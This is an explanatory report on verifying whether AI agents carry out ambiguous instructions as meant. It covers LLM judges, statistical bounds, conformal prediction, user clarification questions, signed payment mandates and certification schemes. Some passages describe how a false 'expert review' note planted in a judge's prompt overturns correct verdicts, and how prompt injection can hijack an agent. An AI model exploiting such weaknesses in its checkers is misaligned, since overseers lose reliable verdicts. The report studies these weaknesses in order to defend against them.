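A judge can find the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models use tools to judge runs, then judge them again with a false note added that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts, depending on the model and the benchmark. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as required, then failed the run in deference to the expert.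 A panel of three language models attributed 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals to this kind of deference.

The researchers then added one line to the prompt, warning Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier reviews. The share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%.

*StateAct* (2026) avoids much of this influence by giving its checker only the instruction and access to the machine. The checker never sees the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so a confident closing message can't affect its verdict. It has to find the file or database the task names and can't rely on a side file the agent created.

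This design also hides context that the checker may need, such as earlier messages that show whom the manager means by "we". A company could give the checker those messages and still withhold the agent's. Like other checks of the final state, this check would miss a false statement to a customer, so a separate judge would have to compare the agent's statements with the record.

### Narrower questions and panels

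Language models judge compliance better when the questions are narrow. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 runs by coding agents, and three language models judged the same runs. The models agreed closely with the people on specific checks, such as whether the agent had left its environment intact. They had more trouble deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking all its actions through long logs.

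The manager's company could likewise replace "Did the agent comply?" with smaller questions. "Did it delete any account without the test flag?" has a definite answer in the database, but a short program could answer it more reliably than a judge. Better rubrics help least with the questions that need a judge, such as whether "we" covers the contractor.

Another common proposal is to use several judges. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a second judge from a different model family review scores that automatic rules had marked as suspicious. Across 9,218 runs by 42 models, this audit removed 143 scores that gave credit the record didn't support, including credit for empty outputs. The audit covered only scores that triggered a rule, so it doesn't show how many plausible-looking mistakes remained.

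Asking one model to judge the same run several times may add little. Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts from the step-checking judge, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The majority verdict missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases the judge had not flagged the run in any of its three verdicts.

Different models make different mistakes to some extent. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini there were 48, mostly good runs that the judges had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, mostly failed runs that the judges had passed, often ones in which the agent had ignored a condition such as "nearest" or done only part of the task. But 18 of GPT-5-mini's 48 were failed runs it had passed, and Qwen2.5-VL had wrongly passed 17 of those too, so requiring approval from both models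 would have caught few of these failures.

A panel of models is least reliable when most models prefer one reading of an instruction and the user meant another. In the study by Councilman and colleagues, all six language models wrote code to copy a file in the same unintended direction, and they might well have approved one another's code.

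## Statistical guarantees in place of proof

A company may be content to know that the agent misreads at most one instruction in a thousand, and to repair the damage when that happens, without knowing that one particular deletion was right. The certificate would then state that, for instructions like the ones tested, the agent's action falls outside the acceptable set at most 0.1% of the time. Checking this doesn't require a definition of sameness of meaning, but someone has to judge whether the agent complied with each instruction in a sample.

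### How many clean trials

Suppose people review n independent instructions, picked at random from the agent's work, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 ⟹ p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests. A bound of 1% requires 299 clean trials. By the same formula, 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials and 0.01% about 30,000. At two minutes per review, 30,000 trials would take one person 1,000 hours.

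Each failure found increases the number of trials needed. For a simulated robot, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many trials it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%. It takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does, 105 if two do and 132 if three do. Overlooked failures weaken the bound. If an LLM judge catches only half of the failures, n trials with no recorded failure support an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n.

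### When a task takes a hundred steps

An agent's task may involve many steps, and small error rates add up. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to fail no more than about once in 1,950 attempts.

The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent. If the errors always occurred together, 99% of tasks would succeed. If no two errors ever occurred in the same task, every task would contain one error and fail. Real agents probably fall between these extremes. An agent that mistakenly takes "last month" to mean February will repeat the mistake at every later step, which concentrates errors in a few tasks. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it.

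Testing whole tasks avoids the problem. By the formula above, 59 tasks without a failure show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of tasks fail, regardless of how errors at different steps are related. The amount of testing is about the same, since 59 tasks of 100 steps contain 5,900 steps.

### Conformal prediction

Counting gives one failure rate for all instructions together. If a model gives a probability to each candidate reading, *conformal prediction* uses a similar sample to decide which readings to keep for each new instruction.

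1. Collect N past instructions for which someone has marked the right reading. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each one a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right reading. A high score means that the model thought the right reading unlikely.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
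4. For a new instruction, keep every reading with a probability of at least 1 − q. These readings form the *prediction set*.

With 99 past instructions and a tolerated error rate of 10%, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.75, the agent keeps readings with a probability of at least 25%. For the manager's message, the model might give 55% to the calendar month, 35% to the last 30 days, 8% to the calendar month with employees only, and 2% to the letters in the name. The agent then keeps the first two readings and asks which one the manager meant.

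The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Write X for the new instruction, Y for its right reading and C(X) for the prediction set. The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − ε

It assumes that the old and new instructions are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. It doesn't assume anything about the quality of the model, but a poor model produces larger sets and therefore more questions.

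The probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new instruction, so a 90% guarantee would hold even if the set always contained the right reading for the clearest 90% of instructions and never for the other 10%. The manager has just written one of the unclear instructions, and the guarantee doesn't cover that particular case. Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that exact guarantees for an individual case are impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) restates that when inputs vary continuously, a method that met this standard would have to return a set too broad to be useful. Researchers have therefore tried weaker guarantees. For instance, a company could calibrate separately for deletions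 and emails to get a guarantee for each group, but each group would need its own labelled examples.

### Robots that ask for help

The best-known use of this method with ambiguous instructions is *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model lists up to four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The robot carries out an option if it is the only one that passes the threshold, and asks for help if several pass.

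Ren and colleagues also covered multi-step tasks by scoring each calibration task by its worst step. The guarantee then applies to the whole sequence, without multiplying the error rates of individual steps. To avoid collecting a new calibration set for every new task, they adjusted the threshold so that the promised success rate would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. They used 400 calibration examples, which took about four hours to label for multi-step tasks.

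In the kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose a right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It asked in 67% of trials. In a task where another robot sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, the target was 75% and the robot reached 76%, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the person, who the theorem assumes always answers correctly. It also doesn't cover how well the robot carries out a plan. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan.

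These experiments used models from 2023. *CoFineLLM* (2025) has since reduced the number of questions by training the model to produce smaller prediction sets. *Conf-Gen* (2026) extends the approach to a chatbot that can keep asking for clarification, and guarantees with a chosen probability that the chatbot has asked enough before it answers.

### From instructions to temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for robot tasks, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates instructions into it one symbol at a time. The system queries GPT-4o ten times for the next symbol and treats each answer's share of the ten responses as its probability. If several symbols pass the threshold, the system also queries a second model, DeepSeek V3, and keeps only the symbols that pass for both. If more than one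 remains, the user chooses. A translation succeeds only if it is sound and complete, meaning that it allows exactly the plans that the instruction allows.

The researchers calibrated the system on 200 delivery tasks and tested it on 20 others, ten times. They then tested it on kinds of task missing from the calibration set, such as relaying messages and greeting people.

| Target | Success, delivery tasks | User helped | Success, new kinds of task | User helped |
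|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On delivery tasks the results were close to the targets, and the second model saved the user a lot of work. Without it, the user had to help with 30% to 36.5% of instructions. On the new tasks, about one translation in five was wrong at the 95% target, yet the system requested help with only 3.5% of instructions, so the user had little sign that the guarantee no longer held.

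Instead of asking, a system can decline to translate. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, give each finished translation a suspicion score. Half of the score comes from translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the instruction, and half from whether five repeated translations agree. The system accepts translations that score at or below a threshold. Let n be the number of calibration examples and E(τ) the number of wrong translations that a threshold τ would have accepted. The system uses the largest τ for which

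(E(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This keeps the *joint risk*, the chance that a translation is both accepted and wrong, at or below α on average. With 200 examples, no threshold can certify a risk below 1/201, or about 0.5%, even if every accepted translation was correct.

GPT-5.2 mistranslated between 42% and 55% of the instructions in signal temporal logic, a related language with time limits. With a budget of 10%, the joint risk was between 6.9% and 9.7%, depending on difficulty. Someone holding an accepted translation wants to know the error rate among accepted translations, which is higher than the joint risk because the joint risk is a share of all translations, including rejected ones. When Wang and colleagues pooled the difficulty levels, the system accepted 34.7% of translations. If the joint risk reached the full 10%, about 10 of every 35 accepted translations would be wrong. For instructions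 in linear temporal logic, where GPT-5.2 was wrong at least half the time, the system could not meet the budget and rejected everything.

### Certifying shared words between agents

Agents also pass instructions to one another, and they may use the same word differently. If one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases", the first may mean any case that raises concern, while the second may take it to mean only severe ones. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, February 2026) proposes certifying words one at a time, using Quine's stimulus meaning, the pattern of a speaker's assent and dissent.

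Both agents see the same events, such as a series of posts on a website. For each event and each word, each agent assents, dissents or stays neutral, and a public ledger records the answers. Let k be the number of events on which both agents took a side, and c the number on which they contradicted each other. With p̂ = c/k, the protocol calculates an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction, the Wilson bound:

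u = (p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k)

Here z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The protocol certifies the word if u is no higher than a chosen threshold and the agents took sides together often enough. The agents then use only certified words for decisions that require agreement. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the ledger.

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated pairs of agents with six colour words and a threshold of 5%.

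| How the agents' usage differed | Disagreement, all words | Disagreement, certified words | Words certified (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| One agent differed on some words | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Unrelated usage | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

When the two agents' usage was unrelated, the protocol certified no words in 95 of 100 runs, which is the right result but leaves the agents with no words to communicate with. When one agent's usage was changed after certification, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6% under the old list. Retesting the words on fresh events removed the affected word and brought disagreement back to about 2%, while the average number of certified words fell from 4.4 to 3.5. After one agent adopted the other's usage and the pair were retested, the average recovered to 4.0.

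In a trial with two differently trained copies of a small language model, two of six words for moderating content, "benign" and "sensitive", passed. Disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, but the second figure is based on at most 100 comparisons.

The protocol's guarantee is slightly weaker than its theorem states, because the Wilson bound is an approximation. With a 5% threshold, a word can pass after 52 comparisons without a contradiction. A word whose true contradiction rate is just over 5% would pass this way in almost 7% of attempts, which exceeds the theorem's 5% limit. An exact bound would require 59 comparisons. The certificate covers only single words, so two agents that agree about "high" and "risk" may still differ over "high-risk". It also assumes that the agents answer honestly during the test.

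Above all, it certifies that two agents agree with each other. If both take "last month" to mean the calendar month, they will never contradict each other, and the phrase will pass even if the manager meant the last 30 days. But the calculation doesn't require both parties to be machines, so the manager could take one agent's place and judge 59 accounts as "test" or "not test". The result would be evidence about the manager's usage, at least for that phrase and accounts of that kind.

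### Whose labels

The protocol for shared words only compares two agents' answers, but the other methods need someone to mark what was right in a sample. The method in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) certifies agents without looking inside the model, but it also needs a test of whether an answer is acceptable. When the labels are majority votes among experts, the guarantee is about what the majority would say (*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, 2023), and collecting more votes often doesn't resolve the disagreement.

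Sundarsingh and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous instruction from their own data. It tells a robot to stay out of a certain region until it reaches street 4, "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the robot may make the delivery at any time, or that it has to reach street 4 first. The researchers marked the first reading as correct and acknowledge that a user who meant the second would not get the promised success rate. The data used for *SCP-NL2TL* contain 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas, and no score based only on the instruction and its translation could be correct for both formulas.

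Defenders have two replies. The first is that mistakes in the labels usually make the method more cautious, apart from some adversarial cases, according to *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022). The model tends to give a random wrong label a low probability, which raises the threshold q and enlarges the prediction sets. This is reassuring about slips, but less so about a misreading that the labellers share with the model, because the model then gives the wrong label a high probability and q stays low. The second reply is to let the user do the labelling. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot that collects its examples from the people in its home, who tell it what they meant. That seems right for a household or a manager that regularly makes similar requests, but it won't help with a kind of instruction the manager has never given before.

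### Instructions that change

A sample from last year may not represent this year's instructions. Wang and colleagues tested this by calibrating on one level of difficulty and testing on another. The joint risk exceeded the 10% budget in four of six combinations, reaching 15.1% in the worst. Adding a filter that rejects instructions unlike those in a reference set brought three of the four back within the budget. It didn't help in the worst case, where the new instructions looked similar to the reference set. Two of the three tests without any change in difficulty also exceeded 10%, so the results don't isolate the effect of changing difficulty.

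If the company knows how the mix of work has changed, it can correct for the change. Suppose deletions made up 10% of the test but will make up 20% of the agent's work. Each failure on a deletion then counts double. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) includes this correction in its bounds. The correction requires known proportions, and it can't make up for cases that the test left out altogether.

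### Rare failures and attackers

Some failures are too rare to show up in a sample of practical size. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, calculates that 520 trials without a failure favour a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A clean record therefore provides hardly any evidence about rare harms.

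One remedy is to construct the rare case instead of waiting for it, though the tester has to think of the fault first. For example, a tester who suspects that the agent searches account names for "test" can plant an account called Contest Ltd. Suppose such a test would expose an unsafe agent 90% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one test that finds no fault is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean ordinary trials at a failure rate of 0.1%.

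Li and colleagues bound the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure not seen so far, including kinds nobody has thought of. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every run and stops at the first good result. An ordinary 95% bound does not, because each check is another chance to get a misleadingly good result. In an experiment with records of real coding sessions, sorted into 538 kinds of failure, bringing the bound below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions, all correctly labelled. Using an automatic labeller with human spot checks cut the number of correct labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. A 10% bound is useful for deciding whether to go on testing, but it is far too loose to rule out a rare disaster. It also ignores severity, so a new kind of typing error counts the same as a new way of wiping a database.

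Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random. Hu and Su (2026) found in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that when others controlled part of what a model read, a nominal 90% guarantee held only 74% of the time, and coverage of the most vulnerable questions fell from 87% to 47%. Defenders of statistical guarantees can fairly answer that a rate measured on ordinary work was never meant for hostile input, where proof is the better tool. A theorem that a library never crashes covers every file, including an attacker's. The manager's company could enforce "never delete an account without the test flag" on every run in the same way, and measure an error rate only for the choices the rule leaves open, such as what "last month" means.

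## User approval and signed records of intent

The agent can ask the manager, who is the best authority on what the message meant, so the company doesn't have to estimate how often the agent misreads "last month". But questions take up the manager's time, and "Is this specification correct?" is hard to answer well. The manager can more easily say what should happen in a particular case.

### Asking about the cases that differ

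Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system for programmers on this idea, called TiCoder. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test gives an input and a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
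4. The user accepts the test, rejects it, or says that the program isn't meant for such an input. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer and may ask again.

Suppose a programmer wants a function that accepts two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as "aa_bb". Some candidate functions also accept "aa_bb_cc". TiCoder prompts the programmer to say whether the function should accept that text, and removes those candidates if the answer is no.

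If G⁺ is the set of candidates that pass test t and G⁻ the set that fail it, the test's score is

s(t) = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|)

An even split scores 1, and either answer removes half the candidates. A test on which all the candidates agree scores 0, because the answer can't distinguish between them.

Fifteen people tried the method in a controlled study. In each of three tasks, they had to find the one correct program among five. When all five appeared at once, participants were right 40% of the time. When they first judged two tests and TiCoder removed the programs that contradicted their answers, they were right 84% of the time. In a third version, they supplied the correct outputs themselves and were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%. More than half of the participants were doctoral students, although Lahiri, who worked on the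 study, later described them as professional developers.

Some of the gain came from having fewer programs to inspect. The researchers had chosen tests that left three or four of the five programs, so a random guess would have been right 25% to 33% of the time instead of 20%.

The study also showed that users can give wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the proposed answer 0 correctly accepted it. Half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3. A wrong answer removes every correct program, since all of them contradict it. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question. They also suspect that people might have accepted 3 if the test had proposed it.

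Even if a user answers every question correctly, the answers can only help select among the programs the model has written. In a larger test with a simulated user who never made mistakes, asking one question raised GPT-4-32k's accuracy on a set of programming exercises from 67% to 82%, and asking five raised it to 84%. For about 13% of the exercises, none of the model's 100 candidate programs was correct, so no number of questions would have helped.

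### Two questions for the manager

The same method can separate the three defensible readings of the manager's message. Each question is whether the agent should delete a particular account.

| Account | Calendar month | Last 30 days | Calendar month, team only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | no | yes | 1/2 |
| A2 | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| A3 | no | yes | no | 1/2 |
| A5 | yes | yes | no | 1/2 |
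| A4, A6 | no | no | no | 0 |

A yes-or-no answer divides three readings into at most two groups, so one question won't always be enough, but two will. The agent can ask about A1 first. If the manager says no, only the 30-day reading is left. If the manager says yes, a question about A5 decides between the other two. If the three readings are equally likely, the agent asks an average of 1⅔ questions.

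Stopping after one question is risky, however, because the list omits a possible reading. The manager might have meant accounts that the team created in the last 30 days, which are A2 and A3. This manager would also say no to A1, and the agent would then delete A5 by mistake. Always asking about both A1 and A5 distinguishes all four readings and adds only a third of a question on average.

Even with 6,000 accounts, two well-chosen questions could separate the four readings, which is the method's main attraction. But an answer about one account doesn't always reveal the rule behind it. The manager might agree to delete A5 because "we" includes contractors, or because this account is obviously rubbish. The difference would matter if the agent applied the same rule next month.

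### Approvals that say little

How reliable these answers are depends on how carefully the manager considers them. Most testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts missed the planted dangerous command. In the TiCoder study, all five people who had to judge a wrong test in the underscore task rejected it. The comparison is weak because the TiCoder group was so small and each person was on a video call with a researcher. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that users of coding agents approve almost every prompt, so approval can become a habit, whereas TiCoder favours questions on which the candidates disagree.

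A high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, since most of the commands may have been harmless. The missed commands are better evidence of a problem, but testers could have missed them because they had tired of prompts or because they didn't understand what they were approving. To measure fatigue, researchers could plant similar commands early and late in a long session and compare how many people catch them each time.

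Someone can also read everything carefully and still not foresee a case. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes AP2, a Google system for purchases by software agents. In one example, a user asks for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The user is absent when the sale opens. If the only seats near the stage are behind a pillar, the earlier approval doesn't settle whether to buy them. The merchant can require the user to come back and confirm, but only if the merchant notices the problem.

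People also change their minds. A shopper who tells an agent to buy some shoes when the price falls below $100 may find a pair elsewhere the next day. The approval stays valid until it expires or the shopper withdraws it, and the withdrawal has to reach the agent before it buys the shoes. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, separates this process into five facts: someone decided to stop the agent, a system sent the order, the right component received it, that component applied it, and an observer saw the agent stop. Evidence for one fact doesn't establish the next. If two copies of the agent are running, proof that one has stopped doesn't show that the other has. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo a purchase it has already made.

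### What a payment mandate contains

AP2 uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy. Signing requires a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text hasn't changed since. The merchant receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate covering the money.

If the user is present, both mandates are *closed*, meaning they cover one exact basket and payment. If the user will be absent, they approve *open* mandates, which set limits. The agent later signs closed mandates for a purchase within those limits.

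| Part of the mandate | What it states | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Type and version | Which rules apply | The verifier supports exactly that version |
| Basket and its hash | The merchant's signed description of the purchase | The approved basket is the one at checkout |
| Allowed merchants | A list of sellers | The seller is on the list |
| Line items | Acceptable product numbers and quantities | The basket contains those quantities and nothing else |
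| Payee, amount, payment method | Exact values, or lists and a price range | The payment matches them |
| Payment date | A date or a range of dates | The payment falls within it |
| Recurrence and budget | How often the agent may pay, and how much in total | The limits still hold, if someone has tracked earlier payments |
| Reference | The hash of the open checkout mandate | The payment belongs to that shopping task |
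| Agent's public key | Which key may complete the purchase | The holder of that key signed the purchase |
| Creation and expiry times | When the mandate is valid | It hasn't expired |

Ordinary code, not a language model, has to make these checks, and any limit the code doesn't recognise counts as failed. The table has no entry for "close to the main stage". Someone could define a new kind of limit for it, but only with an exact rule, such as a list of seating blocks.

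In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shopping agent works out what the user wants and then writes the mandate. The specification does not cover how the agent works this out. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code, then displays the text and obtains the user's consent. In one arrangement, the user signs the mandate with their own credential. In another, the company that provides the agent signs it, and merchants trust that the company obtained the user's consent.

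A user's approval depends on what the screen displays. In a worked example in the AP2 documentation, the open mandates are valid for an hour and allow one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200. Nineteen seconds later, the agent signs a purchase at $199. The product's title in the open mandate is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". The size, women's 9, appears only in the product number, the field the verifier compares. If the screen displayed only the title, someone could approve the wrong size and every check would still succeed.

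An earlier version of AP2 recorded the request in the user's own words. Its example, "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", came with no list of merchants or products, so a program could check little beyond the expiry time and whether the shoes were refundable. The newer mandates are much easier to check but have no field for the original request. Someone who later wants to know whether the agent misread the user would need both the original request and the mandate.

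### Other records of authority

Mastercard developed a similar system with Google and describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, the record combines the user's verified identity, the instructions they gave the agent, and the resulting transaction. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, is meant to provide cryptographic evidence that the agent stayed within the scope a person delegated. Despite the name, this evidence concerns the agent's authority, not what the person had in mind. The Paypers reports that when a purchase is made in the user's absence, the record helps merchants judge whether to ask for further confirmation.

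Mih (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, proposes a way to check records from several companies. Mih's and Abak's proposals are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and neither is a standard. Mih starts from another draft, in which an auditor determines "whether recorded behaviour matched the User's intent and the authorization in force". A program can do part of that work by recomputing hashes to confirm that the record of an action refers to a particular authorisation, and by combining several results into one verdict using a fixed rule.

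Mih calls the rest "irreducibly semantic", such as whether two records concern the same person, or whether "approved" means the same thing at two companies. Someone has to define the answers in advance, and no language model may decide them during the check. Unstated assumptions are a danger here. In one trial Mih reports, two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of a shared set of test cases, partly because of a condition that neither side had stated.

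### Three claims that a signature can seem to support

Suppose the manager signs a mandate to delete all accounts from February that have the test flag. The agent deletes A1, A2 and A5. Someone might take the signed record as evidence for any of three claims.

| Claim | What the signature contributes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approved this text | Strong evidence | Nobody else used the key, and the screen displayed the text correctly |
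| The deletion was within the listed limits | Proof that nobody altered the limits | The log of the deletion is accurate |
| The deletion was what the manager meant | The manager's word that the limits were right | The manager read and understood them, foresaw this case and hadn't changed their mind |

The third claim follows from the second if the limits are a sound specification of the instruction, but the signature's only evidence for that is the manager's testimony. A manager who meant only employees, and didn't think of the contractor, would have signed the mandate truthfully and still lost an account they wanted to keep. Matching hashes can't rule this out because, as Abak puts it, a matching hash "does not establish semantic equivalence, correctness, authority, or truth".

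The testimony would be stronger if the screen listed each account with its creator, so that the manager saw "qa-dan, created by a contractor" before signing. The record could also include the manager's answers about A1 and A5. A signed "yes" to A5 is much better evidence about A5 than a signature under a general rule, because it shows that the manager considered the disputed case.

### The case for bounded authority

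Designers of these systems can reply that a record is useful even if it doesn't establish what the user meant. AP2 assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that takes control of an agent, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent's account of what its user wanted is unreliable, but a merchant's ordinary program can still refuse a purchase outside the mandate. In the sneaker example, a hijacked agent could spend at most $200, on one product at one shop.

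The $200 limit holds only if somebody prevents repeat purchases. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse a mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, but it relies on the agent's software outside the language model to follow this rule. The payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but the protocol doesn't require them to. A firm limit therefore requires at least one of these companies to track the purchases made under each mandate.

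Haryanto argues in *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* that training can make a model more likely to do what people want, but can't show that a particular action had permission. Haryanto proposes that an accountable person or institution, never the agent, write each mandate. It would contain a goal in ordinary language, exact limits such as "at least six months of cash in reserve", guidance for borderline cases, an expiry time, and the name of someone to consult about anything outside the limits.

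A program would check the limits first, and a language model would then compare the action with the goal and the guidance. The model could stop an action that passed the limits but could not approve one that failed them. This keeps the user's purpose in the record without letting a mistaken model loosen the limits. Haryanto has not built the system, and a model that shared the agent's misreading would still allow the action.

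The case for a clear record of responsibility is strong because, after a bad purchase, the mandates can help show whether the merchant changed the basket, the agent exceeded its limits, or the user approved exactly what arrived. Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent misreads the instruction and writes the mistake into the mandate, and the user approves it without noticing, because every later check succeeds. AP2 leaves the rules for resolving such disputes to others. If those rules treat the signature as proof of what the user meant, the user will pay for the agent's mistake. It would be fairer to ask first what the screen displayed and whether an attentive person would have noticed the mistake.

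## Procedural and substantive assurance in certification schemes

A signed mandate concerns one purchase or one deletion, but a company deciding whether to give an agent any access to its database is more likely to ask for an auditor's certificate. The auditor may have gathered two kinds of evidence. *Procedural assurance* is evidence that people followed prescribed steps, such as reviewing the agent's permissions every quarter. *Substantive assurance* is evidence that the result has the property claimed, such as a test in which the agent deleted the right accounts. Critics of certification argue that auditors mostly collect the procedural kind, and that it reveals little about results.

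### What the AI schemes examine

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. A guide by the compliance vendor Nexurion, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, explains that the certificate covers this system, not a model or product. The organisation chooses the scope, states which of the standard's 38 controls apply, and runs the system long enough for an outside body to sample the evidence.

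Some controls do concern the product, including one that requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems. An auditor can confirm that the supplier of the manager's agent wrote such a plan and followed it, without examining any of the agent's deletions. No control makes the certificate depend on whether an action did what a user meant. This is reasonable for a management standard, but a buyer who takes "ISO 42001 certified" as a statement about the agent has misunderstood the certificate.

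The European Union's AI Act regulates products. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that ranks job applicants, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment. According to VDE, a German technical association, the provider generally does this assessment itself in seven of the Act's eight high-risk areas. An outside "notified body" is involved mainly for biometric systems, when the provider has no suitable standards to apply.

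*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* divides self-assessment into three parts. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the essential requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. None of these steps consists of running the system, although the documentation has to include test reports. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body also examines the quality management system and the documentation. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it has to carry out adequate tests itself.

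The requirements behind these procedures are partly substantive. For example, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust for its "intended purpose". But the Act defines that purpose as the use the provider intends, so a recruitment system could be accurate for its intended purpose and still misread what a recruiter asked for. The Act's "instructions for use" are the provider's directions to its customers, not a customer's instructions to the system. An agent that tidies a database of test accounts would probably not count as high-risk.

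The high-risk obligations don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to ensure the necessary standards are in place. Without them, companies were uncertain how to demonstrate conformity, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

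### A certificate for agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to the manager's problem because it certifies a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC sent the July 2026 text to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, along with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. The text has 51 requirements in force. Many demand a policy, a plan or a safeguard, but six demand tests by outsiders, at least every quarter. Five requirements come closest to the question of compliance:

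| Requirement | What it demands | Would it catch the deletion of Contest Ltd, a customer? |
|---|---|---|
| B006 | Safeguards against actions beyond the agent's intended scope and privileges | Only if the agent had no permission to delete customers |
| D003 | Safeguards against unauthorised tool calls and decisions beyond the intended scope | Only if a rule on the deletion tool excluded customers |
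| D004 | Quarterly outside tests of tool calls | If a tester tried an instruction of this kind |
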